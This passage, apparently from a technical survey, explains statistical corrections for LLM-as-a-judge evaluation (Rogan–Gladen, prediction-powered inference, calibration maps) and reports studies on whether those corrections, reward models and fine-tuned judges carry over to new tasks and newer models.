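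SE² = (variance of the judge's scores)/n + (variance of the human-minus-judge differences)/m.

If human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.7, the differences between them have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. The standard error is √(1/10,000 + 0.6/200) = 0.056, which gives an interval from 3.19 to 3.41. The 200 human ratings alone would have a standard error of √(1/200) = 0.071 and an interval about a quarter wider. Without the judge, it would take 323 human ratings to match the combined estimate's standard error.

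A weak judge makes the estimate worse. When the correlation is below 0.5, the differences vary more than the human scores do, and the team would do better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adding a weight λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on all responses − judge's mean on the labelled ones).

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 uses only the human labels. Suppose the labelled responses have a human mean of 3.2 and a judge mean of 3.7. The original method gives an estimate of 3.2 + (3.8 − 3.7) = 3.3. If the human and judge scores have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.7, the best λ is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 3.27.

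The table shows how many human ratings are needed to match each method's precision, assuming 200 labelled responses, 10,000 judged responses and equal spreads.

| Correlation between judge and human scores | Original method | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 141 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 265 |
| 0.7 | 323 | 385 |
| 0.9 | 909 | 971 |

### Choosing between the two corrections

The Rogan–Gladen formula and prediction-powered inference both work for pass rates. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and ignores the pass rate among the labelled responses, which is itself an estimate of θ. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. The margins of error below are for the example with a true rate of 0.60.

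| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±0.068 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.069 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.053 |
| The same with the best λ | ±0.049 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction does slightly worse than using no judge. But it has an advantage when the labelled set and the set the judge grades have different pass rates, for example because the team deliberately labelled many failures. If people pass only 30% of the labelled responses, the judge passes 41% of them, so the average difference is −0.11. Prediction-powered inference then estimates 0.62 − 0.11 = 0.51 instead of 0.60. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 0.60, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

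*Causal Judge Evaluation* confirmed this when it tested its own method, which also relies on a representative sample. When the true rate was about 51% but the labelled set had a rate of 30% or 70%, the method's estimates were off by 14 points and the Rogan–Gladen estimates by less than 1. When the labelled set matched the true rate, the method's typical error was less than a third of the Rogan–Gladen error. A random labelled sample and a tuned λ are therefore the better default.

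### When the judge saves labels

Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the Rogan–Gladen correction beats a direct human estimate made from the same labels. With unlimited judge verdicts and a true rate of 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed 85% on both. None of their seven judges met the general condition on Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

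Part of the shortfall on Chatbot Arena comes from rater noise, since each label is a single user's vote. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of about 55,000 human votes between chatbots. If wins are evenly split and the errors are symmetric, the correlation between its verdicts and the votes is 0.37. With the best λ, 200 votes combined with unlimited judge verdicts would give an estimate about as precise as 230 votes alone.

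To double the value of the human labels, a judge needs a correlation with them of at least 0.71, which the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 only just reaches. A 2025 paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, which *Balanced Accuracy* cites, argues that judges of frontier models won't more than double that value.

Using the judge better can increase the saving. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* trains a classifier to find the comparisons on which the judge is likely to agree with people. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) estimates the judge's bias separately for different groups of responses. If the judge overrates half of the responses by a point more than the other half, and the team knows which responses are in each half, separate corrections cut the variance of the differences from 0.6 to 0.35. This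 shrinks the interval in the rating example from ±0.11 to ±0.08. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly allows the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output.

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports intervals 85% as wide as those from human labels alone on one set of tasks, compared with 93% for earlier methods. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the method requires about 28% fewer labels (1 − 0.85²) for the same width, much less than the 60% saving stated in the paper's conclusion.

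### Causal Judge Evaluation

The most striking claim of saved labels comes from *Causal Judge Evaluation*, published in December 2025. The study took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and collected responses from five systems:

- Llama 3.3 70B, the base system
- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a system built to give unhelpful answers

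GPT-4.1 nano scored every response. A correction fitted to labels for 5% of the base system's responses (about 250) then ordered 98.7% of the system pairs correctly, averaged over 50 runs.

The labels came from GPT-5, not from people. The paper calls them the "oracle" and notes that a production team would normally use human raters or business outcomes instead. The 99% therefore measures how well a cheap OpenAI model, once corrected, reproduces the ranking of a model about 16 times more expensive. It doesn't show how well the corrected judge matches people. The figure of 250 labels also doesn't apply to human ratings, which are often noisier. If the noise doubles the variance of the errors, a team needs about twice as many labels for the same precision.

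The ranking task was also fairly easy. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately unhelpful system. Another compares a model with itself, so the "right" order reflects only chance differences between two sets of responses. Across all sample sizes and label shares, the corrected judge ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 90.9% for the raw judge. Isotonic regression on the score alone reached 91.8%, so most of the gain came from adding response length to the correction.

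The results on confidence intervals are more useful, because the same statistics apply whoever supplies the labels. The estimate is the average corrected score plus the average remaining error on the labelled responses. Each error is computed using a correction fitted without that response. This is prediction-powered inference with a calibrated score in place of the raw one. The researchers compared several ways of computing the estimate's confidence interval.

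| Treatment of the correction | Share of 95% intervals containing the GPT-5 average |
|---|---|
| No correction, raw judge scores | 0% |
| Correction treated as exact | 15–52% |
| Jackknife, which refits the correction with part of the labels left out | 70–89% |
| Bootstrap, which refits it on resampled prompts and adds the remaining error | 93–99% |

The second row shows how much a team loses by ignoring the uncertainty in the correction. With 1,000 responses and 5% of them labelled, the correction is estimated from only 50 labels and contributes about 90% of the variance. The bootstrap includes this uncertainty. It draws prompts at random with replacement, refits the correction on the labelled ones, and recomputes the average, 2,000 times in all. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

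These coverage figures exclude the unhelpful system. The correction fitted on the base system overrated the unhelpful system's answers by 31 points on a 100-point scale, though that system still ranked last. A small labelled sample of its responses revealed the problem, and the paper recommends collecting 50 to 200 such labels for each new system before relying on its average. The paper's claimed 14-fold saving, $4.05 instead of $55 for five systems, excludes the cost of these checks.

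### Comparing two systems

Comparing two systems is riskier than estimating a single average because the judge may grade one system more accurately than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

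| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one correction for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the raw judge's error much larger, and its interval for the difference was entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections gave an interval too wide to be useful, because the formula divides by J, which was close to 0. The PPI++ estimate favored the right winner but overstated the lead so much that its interval excluded the true value.

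In mathematics, the two models were almost tied. J was moderate for both, at 0.52 and 0.40, and the difference between these J values could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points, whereas PPI++ estimated a difference of −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9. A team comparing two systems should therefore label responses from both, run both on the same prompts, and resample whole prompts when computing the interval for the difference.

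The published result should give the raw and corrected figures, the method, and the number of human labels for each system. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and stating which sources of uncertainty the main interval covers. If J is low or differs clearly between the systems, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than choose the estimator that gives the most convenient answer, which would add another bias.

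A team that uses earlier votes to choose which pair of chatbots to label next also needs a method designed for that, because most of the standard intervals assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on the results so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a ranking method that allows for this.

### Why a correct average leaves single verdicts unreliable

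Correcting the pass rate does not change the individual verdicts of the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. If people would pass 600 of 1,000 responses, the judge passes 540 of those 600 and 80 of the other 400. The correction turns its raw pass rate of 62% into exactly 60%, but 80 of its 620 passes and 60 of its 380 fails are still wrong.

A judge's passes can become less reliable while the corrected pass rate stays accurate. If people would pass only 100 of the 1,000 responses, the judge passes 90 of the 100 good ones and 180 of the 900 bad ones. Its raw pass rate is 27%, and the correction gives the correct rate, (0.27 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 10%. But two thirds of the responses it passes are bad. A team that uses such a judge to decide which answers reach customers needs to measure what share of the passed responses are bad, on a sample with the same mix of good and bad responses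 as in use.

In the rating example, the human average is known to within about 0.11 points, but the human-minus-judge differences have a standard deviation of 0.77. After subtracting 0.5 from every judge score, a single human rating can still differ from the corrected score by 1.5 points. More labels make the estimate of the average more precise but don't reduce that spread.

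## Whether a score correction carries over to another task

Held-out labels show whether a correction works on the task they came from, called the source task. A team that starts using the same judge on a second task, the target task, would like to keep the correction and avoid collecting another one or two hundred labels.

A score map carries over to another task if a given judge score corresponds to the same average human verdict on both tasks. Suppose a judge gives some responses an 80% chance of human approval. On the source task, people approve only 60% of the responses with this score, so the map turns 0.80 into 0.60. On the target task, people approve 85% of them, so the map increases the error from 0.05 to 0.25. The Brier score grows with the square of this error, so the error's contribution for these responses rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625.

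### When a score keeps its meaning

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling estimate the average human label at each score, so their corrections can still work on a task with a different mix of items if those averages stay the same. For example, if the target task has more weak responses, the judge will give more low scores, but people may still approve 30% of the responses it scores at 0.30.

A map that matches the spread of judge scores to the spread of human scores can fail on a new task even when the two sets of scores are related in the same way on both tasks. Suppose that on both tasks human scores rise by 0.7 points on average for each extra point from the judge, with the same scatter around that line. On the source task, judge and human scores both have a standard deviation of 1, so the map leaves the judge's spread unchanged, and the scatter has a variance of 0.51. On the target task,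 the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2, so the human scores have a standard deviation of √(0.49 × 4 + 0.51) = 1.57. The map from the source task keeps the judge's standard deviation at 2, which is about 27% too wide.

The mix of answers that receive the same score can also change. Suppose that, among answers the judge grades 4, people give short ones an average of 4 and long ones an average of 3. If the source task has equal numbers of both, the map turns 4 into 3.5. On a target task with only long answers, 3.5 is half a point too high, even though people and the judge grade each kind of answer as before. A correction that used length as well as the score would map these long answers to 3, so it would carry over.

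Statisticians distinguish three kinds of change:

- Under covariate shift, the items change, but people would still give any particular item the same label.
- Under label shift, the share of good responses changes, but the judge scores good and bad responses as before. A "pass" from the judge is then less reliable on a task with fewer good responses.
- Under conditional shift, the relation between items and labels changes, for example because the second task's raters follow a stricter rubric.

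Reusing an increasing score map on another task makes no difference to a team that only uses the judge to pick the better of two responses, because the map doesn't change which response scores higher.

### An audit of 1,176 transfers

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested score corrections on eight English tasks, including school mathematics, coding, summarisation and questions about a passage. A small language model answered 40 questions per task. Judges received each answer with a reference answer and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. For each judge and task, the researchers fitted corrections to 24 answers and tested them on 24 answers from each of the other tasks. They reserved the remaining 16 answers from each test task for methods that use labels from that task.

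Eight small judges, each tested on 56 ordered pairs of tasks, gave 448 transfers. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. Repeating the first 448 with answers from a second model brought the total to 1,176, all declared in advance.

A transfer counts as harmful if the corrected probabilities have a higher Brier score on the target task than the raw ones. The table gives results for the first 448 transfers.

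| Correction | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 source | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 source | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling on all seven other tasks | 168 source | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 target | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target | −0.171 | 9% |

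Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between the harm rates of Platt scaling fitted on source labels (34%) and temperature scaling fitted on 16 target labels (9%). Most of that difference comes from the method, since temperature scaling had a harm rate of 13% even with source labels. Target labels made a bigger difference to Platt scaling, cutting its harm rate from 34% to 12%.

The constant b makes Platt scaling the safer choice within a task, but it is probably a weakness across tasks because it carries over the source task's pass rate. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same probability. Temperature scaling has no such constant, so it carries over less from the source task.

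The 9% also rests on fewer than 448 independent results. A correction fitted to target labels does not depend on the source task, so the 448 transfers include only 64 distinct combinations of judge and target task. The 9% is six of those 64, with a 95% interval of 0% to 24%.

The gains look smaller against a simple baseline. Temperature scaling on target labels lowered the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, but stating 50% for every answer would score 0.25 without any labels. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing false confidence.

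Stronger judges started with better probabilities, so a borrowed map had more to spoil.

| Average Brier score | Raw | Platt scaling, source labels | Platt scaling, 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small judges | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

For the four newer judges, Platt scaling fitted on the source task was harmful in 55% of transfers. Maps fitted on the target task helped Sonnet on all eight tasks, but one judge is too few to establish a trend.

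The labels for these answers came from answer keys, unit tests and word overlap with a reference, not from people, and a small language model determined the labels for 65% of the summaries. Human ratings add rater noise and differences between rubrics, so 16 of them may correct scores less well than 16 answer-key labels did here.

### Equal accuracy gaps, opposite outcomes

Similar difficulty can seem like a reason to reuse one task's score correction on another. Afrin and Shihab measured the difference in difficulty with the accuracy gap, which is the difference between the two tasks in the share of judged answers that are correct.

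Suppose the judge gives half of the source answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance, and both figures are right. The source accuracy is then 50%, and the best map leaves the scores unchanged. The table shows the result of applying that map to four possible target tasks. The first two come from the paper's proof.

| Target task | Correct when the judge says 25% | Correct when it says 75% | Share of answers at 75% | Accuracy gap | Average calibration error |
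|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, same mix | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed meaning | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Same meaning, easier questions | 25% | 75% | 90% | 0.20 | 0 |
| More lenient labels | 45% | 95% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the accuracy gap is 0, the map can be perfect or useless, because the gap depends only on the overall share of correct answers and not on which scores those answers received. A gap of 0.20 is harmless in the third row because the average stated probability also rises from 50% to 70%. In the fourth row, that average stays at 50%, so the whole gap becomes error.

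The accuracy gap also correlated only weakly with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25 across the first 448 transfers (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 with answers from the second model. Computing both the gap and the change in Brier score from the same labels would have raised the first correlation to 0.44, so a team that checks this on its own data needs separate labels for each. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 target labels was a better warning sign and predicted the error after correction for both sets of answers.

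Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the gap into a certificate, a rule that rejects a map only when the labels show with 95% confidence that its calibration error exceeds a tolerance. The rule subtracts three terms from the accuracy gap: the change in the average mapped score, the map's average error on the source task, and a margin for sampling error. It rejects the map if the result exceeds the tolerance. With 1,024 labels per task, the margin is 0.33, so at a tolerance of 0.10, the gap must exceed 0.43 after the first two terms are subtracted.

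A map that the certificate doesn't reject may still be bad. In simulations built from the judges' records, nearly every transferred map exceeded the tolerance, but the certificate detected only 13% of them with 1,024 labels. With 16 labels, it could never reject a map, because the margin is 2.67, which is larger than any possible gap.

This weakness comes partly from making the comparison indirectly, through the source task. The same target labels can be used to compare the average mapped score directly with the share of correct answers. With 1,024 labels, the margin for that comparison would be 0.11 if computed in the same cautious way.

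*Causal Judge Evaluation* uses the direct comparison as an audit. For each new system, time period, group of users or task, the team labels a small sample and tests whether the labels differ on average from the corrected scores. The team keeps the correction if the sample passes, and otherwise refits it or stops reporting absolute scores. The team tested the audit on new systems answering the same prompts, not on new tasks.

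The reversed task in the table would pass this audit because its errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. A team that relies on individual scores should therefore also check low and high scores separately.

### Repairs without target labels

Some methods adapt a map using only the target items and their judge scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that this cannot work without further assumptions. Suppose every target response gets the same score, and either 25% or 75% are correct. The unlabelled data look identical in both cases, so whatever probability the method assigns will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

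If the type of shift is known, there may be a way to correct for it. Importance weighting handles covariate shift by giving more weight to source items that resemble the target ones. For label shift, another method estimates the new pass rate from the distribution of the judge's scores. The researchers tested both in simulations where they controlled what changed.

| What changed | Brier score, source-fitted Platt scaling | Brier score with the repair |
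|---|---|---|
| The mix of items, in a test designed to need weighting | 0.324 | 0.256 |
| Only the share of correct answers | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| Only what each score means | 0.314 | 0.313 |
| Real tasks, with importance weighting | 0.362 | 0.362 |

Importance weighting worked when its assumptions held but made no difference on the real tasks. A simple classifier could usually separate source questions from target questions perfectly by their words, so no source items could stand in for target ones. The label-shift repair did worse, leaving 49% of the real transfers with a higher Brier score than the raw judge. Without target labels, the best option was temperature scaling fitted on all the other tasks together.

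### Transfers between graded scales

Lyu and colleagues tested transfer with human ratings from seven benchmarks with five-point scales: four SummEval criteria, Topical-Chat's overall ratings, FLASK and HelpSteer2. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, they fitted each correction on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to the other six. The table gives the mean ranked probability score, where lower is better. The last column gives the share of the improvement over the raw judge that remained after transfer.

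| Correction | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.096 | 1.096 | – |
| Temperature scaling | about 0.81 | 0.825 | about 95% |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.489 | 0.732 | 60% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.450 | 0.786 | 48% |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.473 | 0.850 | 39% |

Human-Residual Steering, which corrects the judge's hidden state, beat Dirichlet calibration on its own benchmark but did worse than it after transfer to another task. Temperature scaling kept nearly all its benefit, but that benefit was small to begin with. The number of trained parameters doesn't fully explain how much benefit a method loses in transfer, because LoRA fine-tuning trains far more parameters than steering and still transferred better.

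Results differ widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. A steering correction fitted on SummEval's fluency ratings scored 0.201 on its consistency ratings, almost the same as the 0.199 from a correction fitted on consistency itself. This transfer is unusually easy because the same three experts rated the same summaries on both criteria, and about 85% of the ratings for each are 5s. A correction that mostly learned to predict 5s would do well on both. Corrections fitted on HelpSteer2 or Topical-Chat made the judge worse on several SummEval criteria.

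Lyu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and four of the seven benchmarks use the same summaries. Refitting on the target benchmark was much more reliable. With 100 training items, Dirichlet calibration came within 0.011 of its full-data score on all three benchmarks where they tried it, although it could also use the validation labels.

Better evidence for reuse comes from *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), which kept the question and the scale the same. The paper fitted a map that in effect replaces each judge grade with the human grade most often paired with it. It fitted the map on ratings of how coherent GPT-3's reasoning was on CosmosQA, a set of common-sense questions about short texts, then applied it to coherence ratings on DROP (reasoning over passages), ESNLI (natural language inference) and GSM8K (school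 mathematics).

| Target and judge | Raw accuracy | Map from CosmosQA | Map from the target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, Claude 3 Sonnet | 72.7% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| DROP, Mixtral 8x7B | 34.7% | 66.0% | 77.2% |
| DROP, Llama 3 70B | 67.6% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| ESNLI, Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.7% | 86.2% | 86.5% |
| ESNLI, Mixtral 8x7B | 39.4% | 78.1% | 89.0% |
| ESNLI, Llama 3 70B | 73.6% | 85.1% | 89.3% |
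| GSM8K, Claude 3 Sonnet | 59.7% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| GSM8K, Mixtral 8x7B | 47.5% | 51.4% | 60.4% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 63.9% | 65.8% | 62.9% |

A map borrowed from another task beat the judge's raw scores in all nine cases. The paper describes the borrowed map as only slightly worse than a task-specific one. That is fair for Claude and Llama, but Mixtral did 9 to 11 points worse with the borrowed map. The weakest judge improved most with a borrowed map and also stood to improve most with a task-specific one.

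Accuracy may overstate how well both kinds of map work. On each target, the three judges' raw accuracies differed by 16 to 45 points, but their accuracies were within 3 points of one another after each judge's own map was applied. This would happen if the maps mostly returned the most common human grade, and the study doesn't report how accurate it would be to always give that grade.

Some of the study's other maps show how specific a correction can be to one task. On medical questions, a nurse often chose "not medical" where the judges chose "non-serious". A map that learned to replace the judges' label with the nurse's raised agreement from 6–11% to 68–80%. On SummEval's fluency ratings, agreement rose from under 5% to about 80%, and the map could have achieved this by turning most grades into 5s. That map would be a poor choice for SummEval's coherence ratings, where even a task-specific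 map matched people only about 30–40% of the time.

Subasic and colleagues likewise found that how well calibration worked depended more on the dataset than on any other factor. A single map had already failed within BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric.

### Reusing the questions but not the weights

A team can reuse the questions it asks the judge without reusing the weights it gives the answers. Two studies of SAJA, which fits a small head to the judge's rubric grades, reused only the questions. Kola and colleagues asked about the same general qualities on several tasks but fitted a new head to labels from each one. Lyu and colleagues did the same when they applied SAJA's broad rubric to 11 graded benchmarks. Neither study tested whether a head fitted to one task's labels works on another task.

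Even the questions worked better on some tasks than others. Using them with Qwen2.5-7B and a refitted regression head, instead of a prompt written for the criterion being rated, raised the rank correlation with human scores on SummEval from 0.407 to 0.516 for coherence but lowered it from 0.518 to 0.453 for relevance.

Reusing the head is riskier than reusing a score map because a head can also put responses in the wrong order. In the earlier example, a head with weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for style ranked answer P (grades of 5 and 2) above answer Q (3 and 5). If readers of short stories give accuracy a weight of 0.2 and style 0.8, P should get 2.6 and Q 4.6, so the head ranks the wrong answer first. The rubric's grades are still useful, and refitting the weights to labels from the new task would fix the order.

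### Reuse, refit or abstain

Whether to reuse a correction on another task depends on how many human ratings the team can collect for that task and how much error it can accept. For example, suppose the team uses a five-point scale and will accept an average error of 0.25 points, and the differences between corrected scores and single human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

With 16 labels, the 95% interval for the average error is ±0.39. Even if the observed error were zero, the true error could exceed 0.25, so 16 labels are too few to show that an old map still works. With 100 labels, the interval narrows to ±0.16, and a map with no average error has about a 75% chance of passing. With 200 labels, the chance is about 99%. That is also enough labels to fit a new map, so reusing the old one saves little labelling if the team has to prove that reuse is safe.

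A reasonable procedure follows from this:

1. Compare the two tasks before collecting labels. If the rubric, the scale, the kind of raters, the judge's prompt or the judge's version differs, plan to refit.
2. Have people rate a random sample of target responses. Compare their ratings with the raw scores, the old map's scores, a new map's scores and a constant, using cross-fitting for the last two.
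3. Reuse the old map if the whole interval for its average error lies within the tolerance, it beats both the raw scores and the constant, and the errors for low and high scores are also acceptable. Each half of the scale has fewer labels, so it needs a wider tolerance, such as 0.4 points with 100 labels in each half.
4. Refit if the old map fails or the result is unclear. With 100 to 200 labels, fit a new score map. With about 40, keep the old map's shape and re-estimate only its average error, which will have a standard error of about 0.13 points. With about 16 labels and a judge that states probabilities, fit only a temperature.
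5. Abstain from reporting corrected scores if there are no target labels, or if even a new map can't beat the constant. People then have to grade the responses whose absolute scores matter. The judge's ranking may still be usable, but only if target labels show that it agrees with people's.

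## Whether learned reward models and trained judges carry over

A score map that rises with the judge's score can get the scale wrong on a new task, but it doesn't change how the judge ranks the responses. A reward model or a trained judge produces its own ranking, so on new data it may also rank the wrong response first.

### What a model learns besides quality

The Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever the response that people chose gets a higher score, whatever the reason. Suppose that in one dataset the more accurate answer wins 70% of comparisons, but the answer with bullet points wins 80%, because the chatbot that wrote most of the good answers often used them. A model that scores answers only on bullet points will be right on 80% of the training pairs, and also on 80% of held-out pairs, because the same chatbot wrote those answers too. On a dataset where bullet points have nothing to do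 with people's choices, its accuracy will drop to 50%.

Response length is a real example of a cue that can fail to carry over between datasets. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the preferred response is the longer one in six preference datasets. The share is 59% in Anthropic Helpful but only 34% in RAIL, a dataset about harmlessness. A model that learned from Anthropic Helpful to prefer longer responses would do worse than guessing on RAIL.

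Reward models pick up patterns such as response length. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models for dialogue with a rule based only on length. The models agreed with the rule on 72.6% of held-out pairs, while unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree on 56.6%. Some of the reward models were less accurate than the rule.

### Train on one dataset, test on the others

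Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and from the other two in the same category. The tables show the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B with a rank-16 adapter, trained on each dataset's original labels. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
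|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 falls from 79.3% on its own dataset to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Transfer explains only part of that 18-point drop, because even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there. The loss from transfer is the 11.7-point gap between the two models on Anthropic Helpful, which is about half of the second model's advantage over guessing.

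Measured this way, accuracy drops by an average of 5.2 points over 24 transfers with two model families. The average drop is 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 for the harmlessness ones. The harmlessness figure is low because models trained on either of the other two datasets do better on PKU-SafeRLHF than the one trained on it. A model trained on RAIL gets 96.5% of the PKU-SafeRLHF test pairs right, so those pairs must be fairly clear-cut, and the weaker result from training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself may come from noisy training labels. Without PKU-SafeRLHF as a target, the average drop for harmlessness is 5.9 points.

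The direction of the length preference can't explain these losses, since longer answers win more often in all three helpfulness datasets and less often in all three harmlessness datasets. But the datasets differ in many other ways. The preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People compared the responses in Anthropic Helpful, while the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

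Le and colleagues mainly studied training on labels from a weaker model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on a 1-billion-parameter model's labels for HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. They suspected that training had overwritten the original model's general knowledge, so they added a penalty for moving the hidden states away from their original values. The penalty raised the Llama model's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful to 61.2% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 59.4% to 56.8%.

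On average, the penalty cut the shortfall against a model trained on the target dataset from 6.4 to 5.5 points. Models trained on the original labels fell short by 5.2 points, so better training on the source dataset can reduce the remaining shortfall only slightly, and the team needs labels from the target dataset to close it.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models change their ranking of responses when the prompt calls for a different style. Each of its 1,097 instances has four responses to the same basic question, written in different styles, and four prompts that each make a different response the right one. In one instance, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

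In best-of-N scoring, a model succeeds only if it scores the right response above every alternative. With four responses, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that scored general quality and ignored the request would also succeed exactly 25% of the time, because it would pick the same response for all four prompts and be right once. It would get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right.

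Zhou and Li evaluated 24 model configurations. The table includes the two with the highest best-of-N accuracy. The last column shows how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt.

| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Same order for all phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
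| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The best accuracy of 49.27% is therefore about twice the chance level. It is also consistent with a pairwise accuracy of 70%. If the three comparisons were independent, a model with that pairwise accuracy would get all three right only 34% of the time (0.7³).

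An 8-billion-parameter reward model matched a prompted model almost 30 times its size and was far more stable when the wording changed. But stability alone proves little, because a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly stable.

Judges that scored each response separately did poorly, perhaps partly because of ties. The scoring rule counts a tie, such as two responses that both get a 4, as a failure. This would explain why Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.0%, which is below chance.

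RMGAP is a narrower test than the transfers between datasets. It varies style along five dimensions, such as formality and conciseness, and holds correctness fixed where a program can check it. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people inspected a random 20% of the instances. A poor score suggests that a reward model will overlook what a user asked for, but a model that scores well may still not match the preferences of any particular group of people.

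### Answers from newer models

Even if the task stays the same, the models a judge grades keep changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026), using questions with known answers, mainly olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. For each question, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. It got credit only if it was right in both presentation orders, so guessing would score 25%.

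The researchers split the answering models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. The split follows strength more than age, since one of the "newer" models came out a month before one of the "older" ones. They trained three judges on answers from each group. The table shows results on new questions for judges trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes explanations that led to correct verdicts more likely and those that led to wrong verdicts less likely.

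| Judge | Training answers | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | Older | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| | Newer | 39.6% | 40.9% |
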